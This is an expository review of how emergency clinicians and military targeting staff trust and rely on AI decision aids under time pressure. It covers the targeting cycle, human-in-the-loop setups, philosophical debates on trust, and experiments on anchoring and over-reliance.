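# Trust and teamwork between professionals and AI in urgent medical and military decisions

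## The decisions, the systems and the people who use them

A decision aid is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. Emergency clinicians and soldiers increasingly use decision aids for time-critical decisions, where delay worsens the outcome. For example, a child may lose more blood while a surgeon considers a transfusion, or fighters may leave a building while an officer waits for better information. Older decision aids apply rules written by experts, such as a warning when blood pressure falls below a set figure. Most current interest is in artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that has learned from past data to recognise patterns, estimate risks or draft text.

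The subject draws on experiments in emergency medicine, studies of how people work with computers, military doctrine and the law of war. The main questions are how far a professional with only a minute to decide should rely on the software's advice, and whether an institution should authorize the software in advance to act without waiting for the professional. Medicine and the military are useful to study together because a mistake in either can kill within minutes, but they differ in who is killed and how the mistake is discovered.

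### An injured child who may need blood

When a car hits a seven-year-old, the operator who answers the emergency call knows only what the caller says, and passes it to an ambulance crew by radio and data terminal. The crew sees the child, measures pulse and blood pressure, starts treatment, and later hands over to the hospital with a spoken report and an electronic record. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about this chain. AI still plays a limited part in it, and the clinicians worried that more AI would disrupt the shared understanding of the situation that lets a scattered team coordinate.

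At several points along the way, somebody performs triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care so that scarce staff and rooms go first to those who would be harmed most by waiting. Ordinarily triage only sets the order of treatment, but after a disaster or on a battlefield it can also mean withholding treatment from people whom the available staff cannot save. For this child, triage determines whether the ambulance drives to a specialist trauma centre and whether a full team is ready.

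Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe how teams work at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. A senior surgical trainee and an emergency physician lead the team together. A junior surgeon examines the child while nurses measure vital signs and place a line into a vein. The examination follows a fixed order, with a primary survey of airway, breathing, circulation and mental state, then a secondary survey from head to toe for further injuries. The leaders typically stand at the foot of the bed, so they rely largely on what others call out when deciding whether to give blood.

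To study the decision, the researchers turned twelve past cases into narrated simulations. The narration lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to answer. A real resuscitation takes longer, but clinicians get the facts in the same order: the ambulance report, the first hospital vital signs, then the two surveys. In about half of the 816 decisions, the clinicians first answered before hearing the findings of either survey, and they changed their answers in only 11%.

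That habit affects when an aid can influence a decision. One version of the display gathered the findings as the narrator reported them and marked the abnormal ones. This approach, called information synthesis, organizes the relevant facts without naming an action. The other version added a recommendation, such as "transfuse", once all the facts were in. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Software for reading X-rays avoids this problem because it can process the image before the doctor opens it. In a resuscitation, the software receives most facts when the team does, or later. An early recommendation can still change the plan, but it is based on little information, and by the time the software has more, the team may already be committed.

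A team that misses severe bleeding may lose a child it could have saved. Mastrianni and colleagues name blood loss and brain injury as two of the most frequent causes of preventable death in these rooms. A team that transfuses needlessly exposes the child to reactions, uses up blood, and occupies staff who are needed to treat other injuries. Both errors happen often enough that records of who received blood don't reliably show who needed it, so the researchers had two physicians judge the need from the charts. The physicians disagreed in four of 28 borderline cases, so even in hindsight, whether a child needed blood is sometimes a matter of opinion.

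The decision is also rare. *Indicators of early transfusion in paediatric trauma* reports that 117 of 11,849 children in a trauma register met the usual thresholds for massive transfusion, about eight a year. It cites an American rate of 4% for transfusion in the first 24 hours. At that rate, a hospital that sees 600 injured children a year would transfuse about 24 of them across all its teams, so any one leader would get little practice.

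### A building that may be struck

In a military example, a drone's camera has just shown armed men carrying crates into a house on the edge of a town, and an officer has to decide whether to bomb it.

Armed forces normally choose what to attack through a routine known as the targeting cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six phases:

1. The commander sets the objectives and the end state that the campaign should reach.
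2. Staff develop possible targets, check the intelligence behind each and the lawfulness of attacking it, and sort the results into lists. Protected places go on a no-strike list.
3. Analysts work out which weapon, or which other means, would have the desired effect.
4. The commander approves a ranked list of targets, and staff assign forces to them.
5. Units plan and carry out the missions.
6. Staff assess what the attack did and what should follow.

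Planners usually work 72 to 96 hours ahead in deliberate targeting, and the men with the crates will be gone by then. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan. It uses a smaller loop inside the fifth phase: find the target, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a response, engage, and assess. Under the doctrine, all of this may have to finish in minutes.

Huntley (2022), who advised a strike cell as a US Navy lawyer, describes such decisions in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*. A strike cell is a room where specialists work around the clock. For the house, an intelligence analyst has the video, any intercepted calls, and the reasons for thinking that the men are fighters. A targeting specialist knows what each available bomb would do to the house and the one next door, and estimates the collateral damage,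 meaning the harm to civilians and their property. The lawyer asks how fresh the intelligence is, what ties the building to the enemy, and whether a smaller weapon would be enough. The commander alone decides, and the lawyer has no veto. If the estimated civilian harm is too high for that commander's authority, the decision goes to someone more senior, which takes longer.

The cell has to decide whether the target is really an enemy one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which is the legal test of proportionality. Software can help with both decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the data company Palantir that searches a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always checks the no-strike list, and users choose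 the radius and any further lists. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, an optional AI component scans newer material for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects what it finds. In June 2025, a US Air Force training squadron tested an AI tool that gives dynamic targeting teams recommendations in real time.

A wrongful strike cannot be undone. On 28 February 2026, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part. Huntley points out that collateral damage estimates are also incomplete, since they do not account for passers-by or for explosives inside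 the target that the strike sets off.

Wrongly holding fire also harms people if the men in the house go on to attack someone. But the decision can be less urgent than it feels, and part of the skill is judging how much time there is. Houston Cantwell, a retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying escort for a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from a town. The rules allowed Cantwell to bomb the firing positions, but Cantwell and the second pilot held back because the fire was doing little damage and they feared for the civilians nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions.

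### The kinds of decision aid

The software in these two rooms comes in a handful of forms, and one product often combines several.

| Kind | What the user gets | In emergency care | In targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A warning when a condition holds | Low potassium in a patient about to receive a heart drug | A protected site close to a proposed target |
| Risk score | A probability, or a band such as "medium" | Chance that an injured child needs blood | Expected civilian harm from a given weapon |
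| Image recognition | Labels on a picture or scan | A suspected abnormality on a scan | Possible hideouts in drone footage |
| Data fusion with workflow software | Many feeds on one screen, often with the next step attached | Vital signs and examination findings as they come in | Sensor data, available units and strike options |
| Language model | A summary, an answer or a proposed action in words | Answers drawn from medical literature | Target lists by type and importance |

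Risk scores have the longest record as aids to transfusion decisions. Komori, Iriyama and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of blood consumption score for pediatrics predicts transfusion requirements for children*, developed one from a Japanese register of patients under 16 with blunt injuries. Newer models learn from data how much weight to give each factor. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a review from 2026, summarises a survey of 25 of these models for bleeding and transfusion. Several types beat the older scores, with an area under the curve above 0.9. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who needed blood than to a random patient who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the studies had not tested their models on patients from elsewhere, so the figures may overstate how well the models perform.

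A model can also score high on that measure and still give many false warnings, because the event is rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 injured children need blood, and that a model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 36 children who need blood and 96 who do not. Nearly three in four warnings are false, and a team that learns this may well start to ignore them.

Fusion software raises a different worry because it provides the whole picture on which people base their judgments. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 campaign against Iran, combines radar, imagery and intercepts on one screen and lets a commander go from target to strike plan by clicking. Klare reports that it has included a language model since late 2024. If one feed is wrong, the error carries through to everything that relies on it, and the user no longer has a separate system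 that might reveal it.

The distinction between synthesis and recommendation applies to all of these forms, but it is unclear in practice. A reader may take a risk band as a suggestion to act, even though it doesn't name an action. An emergency physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed imagined reading "medium risk" on the display and wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

### Who has to act, and who can only stop it

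The same software can leave a person with very different amounts of control, depending on how it is set up. These setups are usually classified by what happens if the person does nothing.

Specialists say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The defibrillators in many public buildings mostly work this way. They analyse the heart rhythm, then wait for a rescuer to press the button. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless somebody stops it. Some warships carry a gun that, in its automatic mode, fires at incoming missiles unless the crew orders it to hold. With the human "out of the loop", the system acts alone, as an implanted defibrillator does when it shocks a failing heart while the patient is asleep. The last two arrangements are forms of delegation because the system makes the decision, even if somebody can overrule it.

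Under time pressure, these arrangements can produce opposite results. If an overloaded officer doesn't respond in time, a strike that needs approval does not happen, but one that the officer can only veto goes ahead. Both running examples require approval, at least on paper, because a doctor orders the blood and a commander orders the strike.

Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" no longer adequately answers worries about military AI, because AI will spread so widely through command work. They put more weight on training commanders to work with the software and challenge it. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, urges European forces to change how they delegate authority so that they can act faster, and to balance that speed with legal and ethical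 safeguards. An officer with only a few minutes to decide may find it hard to do both.

### Why urgent advice is hard to check

American law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, states that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. A program that uses a few routine facts to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can be exempt, but not if it predicts whether the event will happen within the next 24 hours.

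Help is therefore hardest to check when it is most wanted. To verify a recommendation to transfuse, a trauma leader would have to go back over the pulse, the blood pressure and the examination, which is most of the work of deciding without the software. To verify that a house holds only fighters, the strike cell would have to keep watching it or ask for more intelligence. Deliberate targeting leaves time for that, but dynamic targeting often does not. People may also skip the check before time runs out. In the trauma experiment, clinicians missed the deadline in only eight of 816 decisions, but many had settled on an answer while the facts were still coming in. Without a second look, people have less chance to notice that they are following bad advice (over-reliance) or dismissing good advice (under-reliance).

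Medicine and the military both do checks before an urgent decision arises. The FDA oversees software for urgent medical decisions as a medical device, and the U.S. Air Force wants objectives, priorities and rehearsed procedures in place before a target appears. This preparation can show how a decision aid performs across many cases, but it can't show a trauma leader whether a particular child is an exception, or a commander whether a house has become a school since the map was last updated.

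## What it means to trust a decision aid

A surgeon who gives a child blood because a screen shows "transfuse", without rechecking the findings, accepts that the child may suffer if the software is wrong. Researchers call the willingness to accept that risk "trust", and what the surgeon does with the advice "reliance". Trust and reliance usually go together, but in an emergency one can occur without the other.

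### Willingness and action

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on how people work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Trust alone carries no risk, so a manager who trusts an employee takes a risk only when they act on that trust, for example by handing over an important account.

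Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from both predictability and gambling. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but this makes people less willing to bring it. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather, because there is no other party to trust. Forecasters don't change this, since they only supply likelihoods. A risk score for bleeding is rather like a forecast, so it fits their account of trust poorly.

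Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, widened the definition to include machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or not, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes the person's intentions and, through them, their actions. Other factors can interfere, such as when an operator trusts a machine and means to use it but doesn't have time to switch it on. Operators who are very confident in their own skill also tend to work by hand if they doubt the machine.

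Suppose a medic is treating a wounded soldier who can barely breathe, and a handheld aid recommends putting a needle into the chest. The medic has seen the aid fail before and distrusts it, but has no time for a proper examination and nobody to ask, so the medic follows the advice. The medic relies on the aid without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues note that people sometimes cooperate with those they don't trust because they have no alternative.

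The medic's choice to follow the aid shows only that the medic thought it was better than a guess, not that the medic was willing to depend on it. If a doctor came on the radio, the medic would stop using the aid at once. A manufacturer would therefore be wrong to count this case as a sign of users' confidence in its product.

People can also trust a tool without relying on it. Suppose an officer has used a target-recognition tool for months and would still act on its labels, but a superior has ordered the team to ignore it because the enemy has started using decoys.

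In both the medical and the military case, someone other than the person deciding is in the most danger. Mayer's manager mainly risks their own reputation. The medic and the officer may feel guilt or end up in court, but a patient or a family in the next house could die. A professional's willingness to depend on an aid doesn't mean that the patient or the family has agreed to it.

An aid's trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify depending on it, regardless of the user's attitude. Mayer and colleagues list three qualities that people look for in each other: ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See translate these for machines as performance (how reliably the machine works), process (whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). All of them depend on the task. Mayer and colleagues say that anyone who asks "Do you trust them?"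 should add "to do what?" A mapping tool might be trustworthy for listing the schools near a target but not for judging who is inside a house.

### Matching trust to the aid

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted the navigation system too much. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills had too little trust and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

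In a time-critical decision, trust has to fit the case at hand, because trust that matches a model's average reliability can still be wrong for every patient. If a model gives correct advice for 95% of older children and 65% of toddlers, and a hospital sees equal numbers of each, the model is right 80% of the time overall. A team leader who treats it as 80% reliable for every child trusts it too little with older children and too much with toddlers. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust follows differences between a machine's functions or moment-to-moment changes in its performance, and "resolution" for how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes.

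Mismatched trust can lead to two errors of reliance. Over-reliance means following advice one should have rejected, or missing a problem because the aid raised no alert. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice one should have followed. Researchers also call these errors automation bias and algorithm aversion, though those names suggest that the cause is psychological, which it may not be. For example, a medic who distrusts the aid may still follow bad advice because there is no time to do anything else.

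It is harder to say which advice a person "should" have rejected. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a demanding standard, by which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who always follows a very accurate system doesn't meet this standard, even if the results are good.

In an emergency, a clinician may be unable to tell when a decision aid is wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, a clinician working alone is right in 80, and the clinician has no way to tell in time which advice is wrong. Following the aid every time gives 90 correct decisions, while overriding it in 20 cases picked at random gives about 88. In hindsight, the clinician who always followed the aid over-relied on it ten times, but no other policy available to them would have done better. Lee and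 See accept that it can be reasonable to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be bad. To review a death fairly, reviewers would therefore need to ask whether the clinician could have recognised that the advice was wrong.

### Trust as a response to the user

Calibration has also drawn criticism as a goal. *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report by the US National Academies, describes a 2021 argument by Erin Chiou and John Lee, of Lee and See. If a person and a machine tend to be right and wrong in the same cases, calibrating the person's trust makes little difference. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than the person would, because this frees the person for something more important. For example, a trauma leader might let software monitor blood pressure while they deal with a blocked airway.

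Chiou and John Lee see trust as a process that develops over repeated exchanges, and they want machines to support it through "responsivity", meaning how well the machine adapts to the person and the situation. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for NATO, have tried to turn this into something that evaluators can score. They propose five working criteria:

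- The machine has what it needs for the task, and warns the user in time if it does not.
- It anticipates the user's needs and notices when the user has missed a signal.
- It is clear who is doing what.
- It keeps track of changes in the surroundings and in its own abilities.
- It puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the user's own when they conflict.

Accuracy alone would not satisfy these criteria. Many recommendations in the trauma experiment came too late to influence the clinician, so they would have been no more useful if they had all been correct. But the criteria are still a proposal, and Chiou and Jessica Lee know of no instrument that measures responsivity.

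The last criterion could also make an aid harder to trust. The National Academies committee warns that people may distrust a system that performs well if it draws on more information than they have. If software advises a soldier to take cover on a street that looks empty, the soldier can't easily tell whether it has detected something further away or has malfunctioned.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

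Many philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for relying on a decision aid. They often start from Annette Baier, who argued that trusting people means relying on their good will towards us, not just on their dependable habits. This is why we can feel betrayed by someone we trusted, but only disappointed by something we relied on. For example, a nurse who invents a blood pressure reading betrays the surgeon, but a faulty cuff that gives the same wrong number does not.

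Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man in pain who goes to his doctor of 15 years does trust the doctor. Software has no motives, Hatherley argues, so it can't wish a patient well. It also can't take on an obligation, because nobody could sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible instead.

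Hatherley concludes that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. If it outperforms doctors, Hatherley worries, they would have a duty to defer to it, and patients would depend on something that cannot care about them.

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that Hatherley's complaint hardly matters, because we mostly want accurate and consistent output from an algorithm, and compares the complaint to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations by itself. In one example, a dying man trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that a transfusion from their daughter would save him. It seems implausible that the man's trust gives the doctor a moral duty to stay silent. The example counts against the idea that trust generates duties, but it doesn't affect Hatherley's other point, that software can't be held responsible for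 a death.

Others reject the assumption that trust must look like a relationship between people. On one such account, to trust a medical AI is to rely on it while doing little to monitor or control the things that make it trustworthy. This definition suits emergencies, where people often can't monitor much. But if it describes only behaviour, a medic who distrusts the aid and relies on it only because there is no time to check would still count as trusting it. To avoid this, the definition would need to require that the person would skip the checks even if there were time for them.

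A third reply is that the good will comes from the people who made the system. *Intentional machines* defends trust in medical AI on the grounds that the technology carries human intentions. Lee and See similarly argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. If a supplier hides a known fault from a hospital, the hospital can reasonably feel betrayed by the supplier, but not by the software.

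Military writers have mostly chosen a less demanding meaning of trust. Balis and O'Neill acknowledge the objection to the word, then define trust in AI as positive expectations of how it will behave, with no assumption about its motives. This definition is enough for deciding whether to follow a recommendation, since knowing whether software can betray anyone doesn't help a surgeon make that decision. The dispute matters more after something has gone wrong. Hatherley's argument is a useful reminder that calling the AI untrustworthy does not identify anyone who can be held responsible.

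### Why accuracy does not settle what to do

A surgeon whose trust in an aid exactly matches its reliability still has to decide whether to act on its advice. That decision depends on how common the problem is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

As with the transfusion warnings earlier, most alarms are false when the problem is rare. Take an alarm for an emergency that 2% of patients have, with a sensitivity of 90% (it catches 90% of real emergencies) and a specificity of 90% (it stays silent for 90% of the other patients). Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 18 of the 20 who have the emergency and 98 of the 980 who are fine, so only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 15.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of figures:

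P(emergency, given an alarm) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This alarm's 90% accuracy isn't very informative, because software that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of these patients and still be useless.

To decide whether 15.5% is enough, let p be the chance that the emergency is real. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm done by acting when nothing is wrong, and C_FN is the cost of missing a real emergency. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when p is above this threshold:

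p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The table applies this to two decisions, using invented figures for the harm each kind of error does. One decision involves a hypothetical targeting tool that has the same error rates as the alarm, and 2% of the buildings it examines are real targets.

| | Check a patient at the bedside | Strike a building |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a positive result is right | 15.5% | 15.5% |
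| Cost of acting wrongly | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of wrongly not acting | 50 | 1 |
| Threshold for acting | about 2% | about 91% |
| Better choice | Check | Do not strike |

So evidence of the same quality is enough to justify acting in one case but far from enough in the other. A nurse who responds to an alarm that is wrong five times out of six is not over-relying on it.

The alarm is most useful to the nurse when it stays silent. Before any result, each patient's risk is 2%, almost exactly the threshold for checking, so there is about as much reason to check everyone as to check nobody. When the alarm stays silent, the estimated risk falls to about 0.2%, and the staff can safely leave that patient until later. If needless treatment did a quarter as much harm as a missed emergency, the threshold for treating would be 20%, so an alarm alone would justify checking the patient but not starting treatment.

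To justify a strike on its own, the targeting tool would need to be far more accurate. With the same sensitivity, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than two in every 1,000 harmless buildings, compared with 100 now. Alternatively, if other intelligence had already raised the chance that a building was a target to about 53%, a positive result would raise it to the threshold for a strike. This works only if the tool and the other intelligence make their mistakes independently, because if both rely on the same drone video, the strike cell is counting the same evidence twice.

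The formula compares acting now with not acting, but a team may be able to look again, though this takes time. The formula also can't determine how bad each error would be, which is a moral judgment. A commander who thought that missing a target was worse than a wrongful strike would get a threshold below 50%, and bombing a building that was probably harmless could then be the better choice under the formula. The legal duty to verify a target still applies, however the commander weighs the two errors.

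### Why reported trust is a poor measure of reliance

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, which are cheap and easy to repeat, but people's reported trust only weakly predicts what they do.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve or reject something, talked to a conversational AI, and then decided again. Between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the link was weak. A participant whose trust in its competence was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on reliance. Participants' opinions before the conversation were a much stronger predictor of their final decision.

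Sometimes people's stated trust in an aid is even at odds with how much they use it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI because it made things up, reasoned shallowly and was bad at mathematics. They used it heavily anyway, partly because asking a human expert was socially harder. Lee and See cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

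People's reported trust in an aid and their reliance on it don't reliably match, even after the aid makes mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier experiments, found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall by a similar amount. Few of the studies had measured what people did after the aid's performance got worse, which is what a hospital or an army would most need to know.

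One explanation is that questionnaires usually measure trust in the system in general, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. Their workload, their orders and the alternatives also affect what they do. The medic and the officer would both answer honestly about their trust, but anyone who used their answers to predict their behaviour would be misled.

How often people agree with an aid is an imperfect measure of trust, because they may have already reached the same conclusion themselves. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, add that a person may carry out a decision made jointly with an AI for social reasons that have little to do with trust.

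Agreement also doesn't show whether people followed the right advice. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and each follows 80. The first follows all the correct recommendations and rejects all the wrong ones. The second follows 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, and so rejects 16 correct ones. Their agreement rates are identical, and they might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire, but the second doctor makes 32 errors of reliance and the first makes none.

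To tell these doctors apart, researchers need to know which advice was correct and, ideally, what each doctor would have decided without it. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in steps, so that researchers could compare their answers before and after the advice. In an emergency, asking for a first answer takes time and may change how the person thinks about the case. Another problem is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. Cohen and colleagues also point out that no laboratory can realistically or ethically make people feel the danger of war.

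## What time pressure does to judgement and the use of advice

Experienced people who must decide quickly rarely compare options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult fires and found that they usually considered a single course of action, which they recognised as typical for the kind of fire they faced. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Clinicians and military officers often decide in a similar way, so advice in an emergency tends to reach someone who is forming a judgement or has just formed one.

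### How experts decide in seconds

Suppose a trauma leader sees a pale child with a fast pulse and a swollen belly. The leader has seen this combination before and takes it for internal bleeding. They therefore expect the blood pressure to fall soon, and they think of the usual response, which is to scan the child and then operate. The leader imagines carrying out this plan and looks for problems. If they picture the child collapsing on the way to the scanner, they change the plan and give blood first. If no change would make the plan work, they consider the next most familiar response. They take the first plan that seems workable, without asking whether it is the best one. If the blood pressure then stays normal, they have a reason to doubt that the child is bleeding.

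The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement when he worked with Klein, who studied experts at their best. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two asked what separates skilled intuition from overconfidence, and agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The setting has to be regular enough for visible signs to predict what happens next, and the expert needs to have had the chance to learn those regularities. An expert's confidence in a judgement is not a reliable guide to whether it is sound.

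By this standard, the same person can have good intuition about one decision and poor intuition about another. A trauma leader who clears a blocked airway sees within seconds whether the child is breathing better. But the same leader has had little practice judging who needs blood, and the feedback on those decisions is unclear. An officer's sense that a house looks like a weapons store may be even less reliable, because the enemy has good reason to change what its weapons stores look like.

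Under time pressure, people rely more on mental shortcuts and less on systematic comparison. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a catalogue of 30 ways in which these shortcuts fail in emergency medicine. One is confirmation bias, in which a clinician looks for evidence that supports a diagnosis but not for evidence against it. A common remedy is a "diagnostic timeout", a deliberate pause to reconsider, but this uses some of the time the shortcut saved.

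### Why the first answer sticks

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic account, people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon, because adjusting takes effort and they settle for the first answer that seems plausible. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites later work that treats stopping early as a reasonable trade between accuracy and time. On that view, a shorter deadline should leave people closer to the anchor.

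The anchor can be the machine's advice or the person's own first view. Rastogi and colleagues describe both with a modified form of Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

final odds = (findings)^α × (advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Here "findings" and "advice" measure how strongly each favours one answer over the other, and the exponents are the weights the person gives them. For an ideal reasoner, all three exponents equal 1. Someone who anchors on the advice has a β above 1, and someone who clings to a prior view has a γ above 1.

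Suppose a trauma leader starts with even odds that a child is bleeding. The findings count three to one against bleeding, and an aid's advice to transfuse counts two to one in favour. With correct weights, the odds are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, or a 40% chance of bleeding. Given the same information, a leader who saw the advice first and gives it double weight gets 1/3 × 2² = 4/3, or 57%. A leader who had already decided against bleeding from the findings, and gives that view double weight, gets (1/3)² × 2 = 2/9, or 18%.

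An aid can also reinforce a mistake the person has already made. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathologists, examined this "false confirmation", in which a wrong recommendation agrees with an expert's wrong opinion. A clinician in a hurry has little reason to look again when the software agrees.

### Experiments that changed the time limit

The earlier experiments on time limits used members of the public without expertise in the task. Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI prediction on screen from the start. The workers first practised on 15 cases and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. The researchers planted errors in eight of the 36 test cases by reversing correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. They rejected 48% of the planted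 errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time regardless of the limit, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree with it in general.

More time reduced the anchoring but did not remove it. In a second experiment, with 479 people, one group worked without advice and another saw the AI's prediction, both with 25 seconds per case. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, the group without advice was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the group that saw the prediction.

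Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite: participants were less likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had less time to reconsider their own answer. They did spatial puzzles and estimated quantities, and gave a first answer before they saw the suggestion. Shortening the time they had for that first answer had effects that varied with the task.

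*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI's recommendation alongside a puzzle with showing it after they had given a first answer, which they could then revise. In each puzzle, participants played a doctor who used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicine to a sick alien. The AI scored 70% on average, with half marks for a medicine that worked but was not the best. In the experiment with 316 people, half worked without a timer and half saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second best.

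| | Score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the timer clearly increased over-reliance but hardly lowered their scores. People without advice scored 15 points lower with the timer, so relying on an aid that scored 70% was mostly a sensible response to being rushed. Rushed people followed more bad advice because they followed more advice of every kind. Under the timer, people who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw it first, and scored about the same. A hospital that looked only at over-reliance would prefer that staff answer first, but it might not if it considered both speed and accuracy.

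### Pathologists and officers against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals behave the same way. In the study, 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This routine task helps to determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

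The researchers measured how far each person had moved towards the AI:

weight on advice = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the AI's. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

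That is a modest rise, and the AI may not have caused all of it. The first estimate was two weeks old, and people who repeat an estimate rarely give exactly the same figure. The formula counts any change as movement, even a change away from the advice. Hurried first estimates were also less accurate, which gave people more reason to revise them. In a separate regression that included both the first estimate and the advice, the coefficient for the AI's figure also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the coefficient for the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

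The countdown did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which a pathologist's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off without the AI, but the pathologist then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases that difference is suggestive at best.

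Overall, the AI reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. They were more accurate using the AI under the countdown than working alone with no countdown.

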